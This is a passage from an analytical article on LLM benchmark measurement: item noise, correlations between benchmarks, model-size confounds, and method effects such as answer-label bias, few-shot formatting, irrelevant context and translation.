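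Item noise could produce a difference like the one for BBQ. Suppose that BBQ's universe scores correlate at 0.60 with those of the reasoning benchmarks, which have a reliability of 0.95, and also at 0.60 with those of the bias benchmarks, which have a reliability of only 0.60. Even with no noise in BBQ itself, the observed correlations would be 0.58 and 0.46, a difference of 0.12. Some bias scores could be this unreliable because they are differences between two groups' results and so contain noise from both. Reliabilities for each benchmark would show whether noise explains the difference.

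Ai2 reached the same conclusion about BBQ with a different method and different models. Its researchers fitted a statistical model with several abilities to answers from 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions, without specifying which ability each benchmark was supposed to measure. They found two main dimensions, which they called general reasoning and safety. BBQ scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. Scores on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, had a correlation with safety of 0.90 in absolute value. These results make it unlikely that noise in other bias benchmarks is the whole explanation.

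WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, is another safety benchmark that correlates strongly with general reasoning. Ai2 found a correlation of −0.89, which is negative because it scored less hazardous knowledge as better. These scores don't distinguish between a model that lacks the knowledge and one that refuses to share it. When Desai and colleagues gave WMDP to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused to answer 666 of 1,000 questions, and they counted every refusal as a wrong answer.

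Ai2's dimensions depend on the benchmarks its researchers chose, six for reasoning and ten for safety, and the models all date from March 2025 or earlier. The ability estimates come from the same answers as the benchmark scores, so a benchmark with many questions helps define the dimension it is later correlated with. This may partly explain why MMLU-Pro's correlation reached 0.97.

Noise seems unlikely to explain most of the disagreement among safety benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and reports that 1% to 3% of the questions are enough to predict model performance. If so few questions are enough, tests with hundreds of questions should have little noise.

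### Two benchmarks with nearly the same ranking

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro have a rank correlation of 0.96. *BenchScope* does not estimate the reliability of either benchmark, but by the attenuation formula, two noisy tests can be expected to correlate at 0.96 only if the product of their reliabilities is at least 0.92. If their errors are independent, the correlation between their universe scores must therefore be roughly between 0.96 and 1. Both benchmarks use multiple choice on this leaderboard, so some of the agreement may come from the format.

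*BenchScope* examined seven groups of models and found the lowest correlation, the 0.88 mentioned earlier, among the largest models. Noise could have lowered this correlation more than the others, since the corrected figure could be anywhere from 0.88 to 1.

*BenchScope* summarizes the overlap among all six leaderboard benchmarks with effective dimensionality. This is the square of the sum of the variances along the data's principal components (the independent directions in which scores vary), divided by the sum of the squared variances. It ranges from 1, when scores vary in only one direction, to 6, when they vary equally in six. The leaderboard's value is 1.7. Removing MMLU-Pro changes it by less than 0.02, while removing the instruction-following test IFEval changes it by 0.30.

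A benchmark that is redundant in this way can still affect the ranking. Without MMLU-Pro, the leading model falls to fourth place and 1,477 models move by more than 100 places. Removing it changes the weights of the remaining benchmarks in the average, and thousands of models have scores so close that a small change can reorder them.

### A correlation that changes sign

The correlation between MATH and MuSR shows how much a universe-score correlation can depend on the population of models.

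| Models in *BenchScope* | Number | Correlation of MATH and MuSR | With model size held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole leaderboard | 4,576 | about +0.50 | +0.32 (3,502 models of known size) |
| Selected subset | 188 | −0.64 | −0.63 |
| Subset, 14 to 35 billion parameters | 111 | −0.68 | |
| Subset, over 35 billion parameters | 50 | −0.30 | |

Item noise cannot explain the reversal, because independent errors pull a correlation toward zero but do not change its sign on average. Correcting for noise would move the two figures further apart.

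The introduction to *BenchScope* calls the reversal a Simpson's paradox driven by model size. In a Simpson's paradox, an association in the whole population reverses within groups. Here that would mean larger models do better on both tests, but among models of similar size, those that do better on MATH do worse on MuSR. The paper's figures do not support this for the leaderboard as a whole. The correlation there stays positive after controlling for size and is positive in all seven groups, including those defined by size. In the subset, controlling for size hardly changes the negative correlation. Some other difference between the 188 models and the rest must therefore reverse the sign.

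Selection by performance can turn a positive correlation negative. If researchers keep only models with high combined scores, a model with a mediocre MATH score gets in only if its MuSR score is very good, and the reverse. Suppose both scores have a variance of 1, follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.50. Their sum then has a variance of 3 and their difference a variance of 1. Selecting on the sum shrinks the variance of the sum but leaves the difference alone, and the new correlation is:

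(variance of sum − variance of difference) / (variance of sum + variance of difference)

Keeping the top 188 of 4,576 models would cut the variance of the sum to about 0.40, which gives a correlation of (0.40 − 1) / (0.40 + 1), or −0.43. Selection alone could reverse the sign of the correlation, but would not quite bring it down to −0.64.

The correlation between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro in the same subset is evidence against this explanation. Keeping the top 188 models by their combined scores on those two benchmarks would lower the correlation from 0.96 to about 0.73. In the actual subset it is still 0.96, so the 188 models still differ widely in whatever those benchmarks measure.

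A mixture of training styles fits the data better. With size held constant, MATH and IFEval each have correlations of about −0.6 with MuSR and with the science test GPQA. GPQA and MuSR correlate positively with each other (+0.69 before controlling for size). The subset may therefore combine models tuned for mathematics and instructions with models that had little such tuning. On the full leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues found that instruction tuning was associated in opposite directions with the specific factors for IFEval and MuSR. *BenchScope* also mentions training style as a possible cause, but nobody has tested this explanation on these 188 models.

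It is also unclear how *BenchScope* arrived at this subset. *BenchScope* describes it as all models with public scores on the parts of each benchmark, and says that it overrepresents well-known models. Yet Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, obtained scores on the parts of BIG-Bench Hard for 4,395 models from the same leaderboard. The published interval for the correlation, −0.71 to −0.54, also assumes that the 188 models are independent, although some are probably related.

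*BenchScope* proves that if two benchmarks have correlation r, no average of them with positive weights can correlate with both at more than √((1 + r) / 2). For MATH and MuSR, the limit is 0.87 on the whole leaderboard and 0.42 in the subset, so an average of the two could represent both fairly well on the whole leaderboard but not in the subset. The paper advises anyone choosing among models of similar size to expect those that score higher on one benchmark to score lower on the other, but the results for the whole leaderboard do not support that advice.

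### Models released years apart

Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in four categories (mathematics, coding, reasoning and other). The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If every benchmark had a reliability of 0.85, correcting for noise would raise these figures to 0.93 and 0.80. The true reliabilities are unknown and could differ between categories, which would change the gap between the corrected figures.

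Some of the individual correlations are also very uncertain, because a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.73 has an approximate 95% interval from −0.43 to 0.98.

Epoch AI warns that the range of model release dates strongly affects its results. The models tested on METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. A low correlation for Fiction.liveBench might therefore be due more to the models it covers than to the ability it tests.

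A wide range of model sizes has a similar effect. Qian and colleagues chose 11 models with clear differences in size, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Among the benchmarks they tested, the average Kendall correlation with others in the same field ranged from 0.52 for the AIME 2024 mathematics competition to 0.79 for ARC and SuperGPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so noise may explain much of its low correlation.

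Their paper also reports a number that could have helped with a correction. When they resampled each benchmark's questions, the rankings from different samples had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.59. Two equally reliable benchmarks with independent errors should not correlate more strongly with each other than each does with a new version of itself, yet most of the correlations between benchmarks are well above 0.59. The average may hide large differences between short and long benchmarks, or the benchmarks may share errors. Reporting the resampling correlation for each benchmark would help distinguish these explanations.

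Desai and colleagues checked the effect of release date by splitting their models at October 2024. The average correlation between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks was −0.51 among the older models and −0.30 among the newer ones. With summarization excluded, capability benchmarks with the same label agreed no better than those with different labels in both periods.

Agreement between benchmarks also varies with the strength of the models. *BenchScope* reports that the effective dimensionality of the Open LLM Leaderboard was 1.60 among upper-middle models and 2.68 among the strongest. A buyer comparing leading models can therefore learn more from the six benchmarks than the whole-leaderboard figure of 1.7 implies. Some of the increase could come from item noise, which also raises measured dimensionality.

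### Holding model size constant

Kearns examined 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, covering skills such as detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and parsing logical expressions. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64. It was 0.93 between two tasks that both involve recalling details from a list, and 0.11 between judging statements about sports and working out who is lying.

To control for model size, Kearns fitted a curve for each task that predicts its score from the logarithm of the number of parameters, then correlated the residuals across tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative.

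By a rough calculation, size accounts for about half of the correlation. If size explains the same share s of the variance on every task, the correlation that remains after removing its effect is (0.64 − s) / (1 − s). This equals 0.48 when s is 0.31, and 0.31 is about half of the original 0.64. For MATH and MuSR on the whole leaderboard, where the correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.32, the same calculation also attributes about half of the correlation to size.

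Controlling for size also makes the remaining scores less reliable, because it removes real differences between models but none of the item noise. If each task had a reliability of 0.90, removing 31% of the variance would lower it to about 0.86. The corrected correlations would then be 0.71 before the control and 0.56 after it. Many of these tasks have only 250 questions with two answer options, so some may have a reliability below 0.90.

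Kearns also argues that the apparent general ability in such data is mostly a stand-in for model size. A standard factor analysis of the 19 tasks found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance the tasks share. In Kearns's preferred statistical model, which includes size and uses log-odds instead of percentages, the three largest factors explain 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is an illusion that appears when size is left out.

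The results do not fully support that conclusion. An analysis that used log-odds but did not include size gave nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor disappeared with the change of scale, whether or not size was included. Size also explained only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor.

### General capability or size and date

These results fit two explanations for why benchmarks agree. Models may differ mainly in one general capability, as the general factor that Hardy and colleagues found might suggest. Or developers may have improved many separate abilities at once by training larger models on more and better data, so newer and larger models do better on everything.

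Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale, which is consistent with the general-capability account. Its median correlation with individual benchmarks is 0.90, but this is weak evidence for that account because the index is calculated from those same benchmarks.

Size alone does not fully explain the correlation, since about half of it remains after controlling for size, and all 15 pairs of leaderboard benchmarks still correlate positively. But parameter count leaves out the amount and quality of training data, and a small recent model can outperform a large old one. None of these studies controls for size and release date together, so the remaining half could still come from differences in training. Desai and colleagues' split by date rules out the possibility that only old models produce the pattern, but each half still mixes small and large models.

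Even a perfect control for size and date would not show which account is correct. If larger models score higher because size increases a single general capability, then removing the effect of size also removes part of the capability researchers want to measure. If size increases many separate abilities, removing its effect eliminates a misleading source of agreement. The correlations would be the same in both cases, and Kearns acknowledges that this kind of observational model cannot establish causes.

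Whichever account is right, the correlation with size held constant is more useful to someone choosing among models of similar size. It is lower in these data, so a second benchmark adds more information than one would expect from the correlation across all models.

Desai and colleagues suggest a related analysis, not yet run, that would remove the main dimension of general performance from every benchmark and correlate what is left. If reasoning benchmarks still correlated more with one another than with knowledge benchmarks, the label "reasoning" would describe something beyond general performance. The analysis would require each benchmark's reliability, because noise makes up a larger share of the scores once the main dimension is removed.

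## Experiments that change how the same models are tested

A leaderboard usually tests every model with the same procedure, so its data cannot show how much of a model's pattern of right and wrong answers depends on that procedure. An experiment can change one part of the procedure, such as the prompt or the scoring, and keep the models and questions the same. If a model's results then change by more than run-to-run noise, the change in procedure caused the difference.

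When models are tested under only one procedure, the model-by-item interaction combines strengths that a model would show under any procedure with strengths that depend on this one. Testing the models under a second procedure separates them. Suppose the interaction variance is 0.08 under each procedure, and the models' remainders on the same items have a covariance of 0.05 across procedures. Run-to-run noise is unrelated between the two sets of answers, so it doesn't add to the covariance. The interaction that carries over is therefore 0.05, and the other 0.03 depends on the procedure. The studies below report other statistics, but most rely on the same kind of comparison.

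### Questions that share a correct answer

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, began with observational data, the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They gave every model and every question a position on a two-dimensional map, using this formula:

log-odds of a correct answer = model's overall performance + question's easiness − distance between model and question

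A model does relatively well on the questions near it, so questions that suit the same models end up close together.

Neighboring questions often had the same correct answer. For each question, the researchers took the ten nearest questions from the same task and counted how many shared its correct answer. They rescaled the result so that 0 means no more than chance and 1 means all ten shared it. This alignment was 0.96 for yes-or-no questions, 0.89 for true-or-false questions and 0.37 for questions with lettered options.

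Results on Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth, suggest a reason. The model BgGPT got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did the opposite. Models that give the same answer every time would produce these results.

A habit of favoring "Yes" or "No" appears in the data as model-by-item interaction, but it reflects no skill at the task. Its effect on the average nearly cancels out when the two answers are equally common, and the two models scored 49% and 51% on Web of Lies. It does not cancel out on Navigation, a task about following directions, where the answer to 145 of the 250 questions is "No". Always answering "No" would score 58% there, and always answering "Yes" would score 42%. A second benchmark with mostly "No" answers would also favor models that tend to answer "No", so the two benchmarks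 would agree partly because of a method effect.

### Removing answer effects from the scores

To estimate how much these habits affect rankings, Luo and colleagues gave each model a separate effect for each of the 41 correct answers in the data. They then ranked the models with and without the average of these effects, leaving all other estimates unchanged. The median change was 61 places. A version of Phi-3-mini fell from 396th to 814th, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B rose from 344th to 97th, although the two models' scores differed by only 14 questions.

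These changes remove a bias, but they also reweight the answers. Each model's effects must add up to zero over the 41 answers, so leaving the effects out amounts to giving every answer equal weight, however rare it is. Seventeen of the answers are numbers that occur only in Object Counting, which has 4% of the questions, so the new ranking gives counting much more weight than the benchmark does. DeepSeek got 61% of the counting questions right and the Phi model 39%, which may explain part of their movement in the ranking.

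The ranking also depends on how the researchers define the effects. When they let the effect of an answer differ between tasks, the median change fell to 22 places, and the Phi model ranked 615th and DeepSeek 229th. Luo and colleagues note that an answer effect can reflect the content of the questions as well as a preference for a label or its position.

Some of the interaction on the map is unrelated to the correct answer. In a separate analysis of 100 models, adding map positions to the task and answer effects reduced the error in predicting hidden answers by about 6%. This remaining interaction may include real differences in capability, but the map cannot show how much.

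### Scoring letters or the text of the options

The map is based on observational data, so it cannot show whether the scoring method produced the pattern. Luo and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with 18 models and 2,399 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. The software counted the candidate answer that a model gave the highest probability as the model's choice. The candidates were either the full text of the options or only their letters.

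| Options in the prompt | Candidate answers | Change in alignment from the row above (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Text | |
| Letters and text | Text | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.00) |
| Letters and text | Letters | +0.06 (0.04 to 0.09) |

These figures are for 17 models and exclude an eighteenth that scored close to chance. Including it raises the last change to 0.09 and barely affects the other.

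The prompts in the last two rows are identical, so scoring letters instead of text must have caused the increase. This is direct evidence of a method effect, but its cause is less clear. Text scoring tends to favor short options because the software did not adjust for length. When the researchers reassigned the letters but kept the options in the same order, models chose the same option 57% of the time and the same letter only 19% of the time, so a preference for certain letters does not fully explain the effect either. The comparison in the table covers only questions with at least three options, so it does not test the yes-or-no pattern, which was the strongest on the map.

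The scoring method had little effect on the ranking of the 17 models. Rankings from letter scoring correlated at 0.98 with rankings from text scoring without letters. Removing estimated letter effects from the scores lowered the correlation to 0.88. The text-based ranking is not necessarily correct, but the adjustment moved the results further from it. When comparing two benchmarks, scoring each by letter and by text would be safer than relying on such an adjustment.

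### Solved examples in the prompt

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni gave 15 open models 2,365 science questions from ARC-Easy, with four wordings of the instructions and four orders of the answer options. They tested all 16 combinations without solved examples, then again with the same two solved examples before every question.

| | No examples | Two examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B's lead over Llama-3.2-3B, in percentage points | −3.8 | +16.6 | +6.4 |

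The average puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead even though it loses without examples. Li and Ni compared 270 pairs of models across ARC-Easy and three other benchmarks, and found 16 in which the winner changed between the two settings and the gap was statistically significant in both. Averaging the two settings gave a single winner for 15 of them.

Fifteen of the 16 reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B, and only one occurred among the 226 pairs without it, so the reversals do not show that rankings are generally this fragile. The two examples lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Easy from 89% to 68%, and the loss ranged from 10 to 51 points depending on how the instructions were worded.

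In a follow-up test, Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier turns in a chat, with the answer options in their original order, and the model's accuracy rose from 67% to 89%. The drop was therefore a method effect caused by the format of the examples, not a lack of scientific knowledge.

This effect, like an AI judge's preferences, could make two benchmarks look more alike if both put examples before each question, and less alike if only one did.

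### When to average over a condition

Li and Ni propose that researchers decide which test conditions to average over before they see the results. Under their rule, researchers should average over a condition if the published result does not name its setting and any setting could stand in for another. The wording of the instructions usually qualifies, because researchers rarely want to know a model's accuracy under one particular wording. If the result names the setting, as in "two-shot accuracy", each setting defines a different measurement and needs its own analysis. Generalizability theory calls the first kind of condition a random facet and the second kind a fixed facet, and a universe score averages only over random facets.

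When in doubt, they recommend analyzing the two settings separately, because averaging when the rankings differ is a worse mistake than separating when they agree. In simulations where the ranking was the same in both settings, separate analyses identified the better model in 89.5% of pairs, compared with nearly 100% for averaging. In simulations where the ranking reversed, averaging wrongly produced a single winner in 64.6% of pairs, while separate analyses never did.

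The requirement that settings be interchangeable can be hard to check. Li and Ni treat the four wordings as interchangeable, but Llama-3.2-3B lost five times as many points under one wording as under another. An average over the four may therefore be a poor predictor of results under a fifth wording.

Every model needs the same prompts, whatever the classification. To test what happens when the prompts differ, the researchers scored each model twice, using half of the wordings and option orders for one score and the other half for the second, and compared the two scores. Averaging over the two example settings produced a false winner in 18.7% of these comparisons, while analyzing each setting separately did so in 3.6%.

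Using only one prompt also makes it hard to tell which questions are difficult for a model. Li and Ni estimated how reliably one prompt measures the difficulty of the ARC-Easy questions for each model, and the reliability was never above 0.65. Averaging over all 32 prompts raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that scored above chance. Some apparent model-by-item interaction is therefore noise from the choice of prompt, and averaging over prompts can reduce that noise.

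### Meaningless text before the question

Two models may also respond differently to text unrelated to the question. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed 10,000-token passages of random made-up words before questions from MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SimpleQA (a test of factual recall) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions). Eight models answered every question 20 times without a passage and 20 times with one, twice for each of ten passages.

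Average accuracy usually changed little, but accuracy on individual questions changed much more. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4's overall accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points, while its accuracy on a typical question rose or fell by 4.6 points more than run-to-run noise would produce. On the tenth of questions where it lost the most, accuracy fell by 26.2 points.

The passages affected different questions for different models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' question-by-question changes was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.02. Noisy measurements could also produce a correlation near zero, so Zhang and colleagues randomly split each model's answers into halves and calculated the change on every question separately for each half. The changes in the two halves correlated at 0.73 on average, and at 0.60 for the least consistent model.

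The Spearman-Brown formula converts a correlation of 0.60 between halves into a reliability of 0.75 for the full set of answers. After correcting for this noise, the average correlation between models is still unlikely to exceed 0.02 / 0.75, or about 0.03. Each model's changes are therefore repeatable but almost unrelated to the other models' changes.

The effect comes from the test procedure, but it acts like item noise in a benchmark average, so adding questions would reduce it but repeating runs would not. It could still be part of a capability a benchmark is meant to measure. For example, if B tests whether models can find an answer in a long document, ignoring irrelevant text is part of the task.

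The effects of irrelevant text also depend on its kind and length, so it should not be treated as one condition. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, Zhang and colleagues compared made-up words with random tokens, web pages and earlier questions and answers. The changes from different kinds of text had an average correlation of 0.37, and the changes from 10 and 10,000 tokens of made-up words had a correlation of only 0.08.

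Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step before answering reduced the typical change on an MMLU-Pro question from 4.3 points to 1.3. A benchmark that requires an immediate answer may therefore contain more of this noise than one that allows written reasoning.

### Different questions for the same purpose

Researchers can also keep the models the same and replace the questions. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that finds questions for a stated purpose, such as "solving puzzles", in more than 20 collections of benchmarks. They chose purposes that already had a dedicated benchmark and ranked eight models on the questions the tool found. They then compared this ranking with rankings from equally large random samples of the dedicated benchmark.

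The control compared random samples from the dedicated benchmark with one another. If small samples were the only problem, the questions from the search should agree with a random sample about as well as two random samples agree with each other. For most purposes, the random samples gave fairly stable rankings. The questions from the search often agreed with them much less, and for some purposes the correlation was close to zero or negative. The analysis included only purposes for which human reviewers had judged the questions at least partly relevant on average.

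Matching the number of questions is a simple alternative to the attenuation formula, but it doesn't guarantee equal reliability. Questions from a mixture of benchmarks may separate the eight models less well than the same number from one benchmark. Comparing two random halves of the questions from the search would show how much of the disagreement comes from noise in those questions.

The paper describes using several search queries for each purpose and choosing, for each model, the query whose questions gave that model the highest score. If the models answered different questions as a result, a model could also move up in the ranking because its questions were easier.

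Noise is still unlikely to explain all the ranking reversals, because the questions differ in obvious ways. Diddee and colleagues examined the reversals and found differences in both the testing method and the capability tested. For the purpose "Hindu religion", the dedicated benchmark asks factual multiple-choice questions, while some of the other questions ask models to complete a passage. For "solving puzzles", one question is about the positions of colored objects on a desk and another asks for help with a crossword. The format, scoring and required skill can all change together, so we can't tell from the study which of them reversed a ranking.

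### The same questions in other languages

Translating the questions controls their content more closely. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 102 models on the 250 mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 MMLU questions in seven languages. They estimated each question's difficulty and its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.

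The difficulty rankings of MGSM problems partly agreed across languages. The average correlation between the rankings in two languages was 0.50, ranging from 0.19 for French and Telugu to 0.72 for German and Russian. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among all the languages at once on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54.

Discrimination hardly carried over between languages, with an average correlation of about 0.10, so a question that separates models well in English may do so poorly in Japanese. Dhar and colleagues checked whether noisy estimates explained the low correlation by splitting the models into two groups and estimating discrimination separately for each. Within a language, the two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.61, which implies a reliability of 0.76 for the full group of models under the Spearman-Brown formula. Correcting for noise would therefore raise the correlation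 between languages only from 0.10 to about 0.13.

The researchers also looked for questions whose difficulty changed by more than the overall difference between two languages. Compared with English, 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions and 31.8% of the tested MMLU questions changed significantly. These percentages exclude the most stable quarter of the questions, which the researchers used to align the difficulty scales. Even if none of those changed, about 36% of all MGSM questions did.

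These changes are more than random item noise, but they could reflect either method or capability. A poor translation can make a mathematics problem ambiguous, which is a fault in the test, or a model may understand the problem in English but not in Swahili, which is a limit on what it can do. Swahili had the most changed questions on MMLU, at 69%, compared with 21% for Spanish. Having fluent speakers review the changed questions would help separate bad translations from gaps in a model's knowledge of the language.

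Models can rank similarly on two versions of a test even though many of the questions differ in difficulty, because much of that difference averages out over the whole test. Dhar and colleagues used difficulty estimates from one language to choose half of the MGSM questions, then compared model rankings on that half with rankings on the full test in another language. For models they had not used to choose the questions, the typical correlation was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on MMLU.
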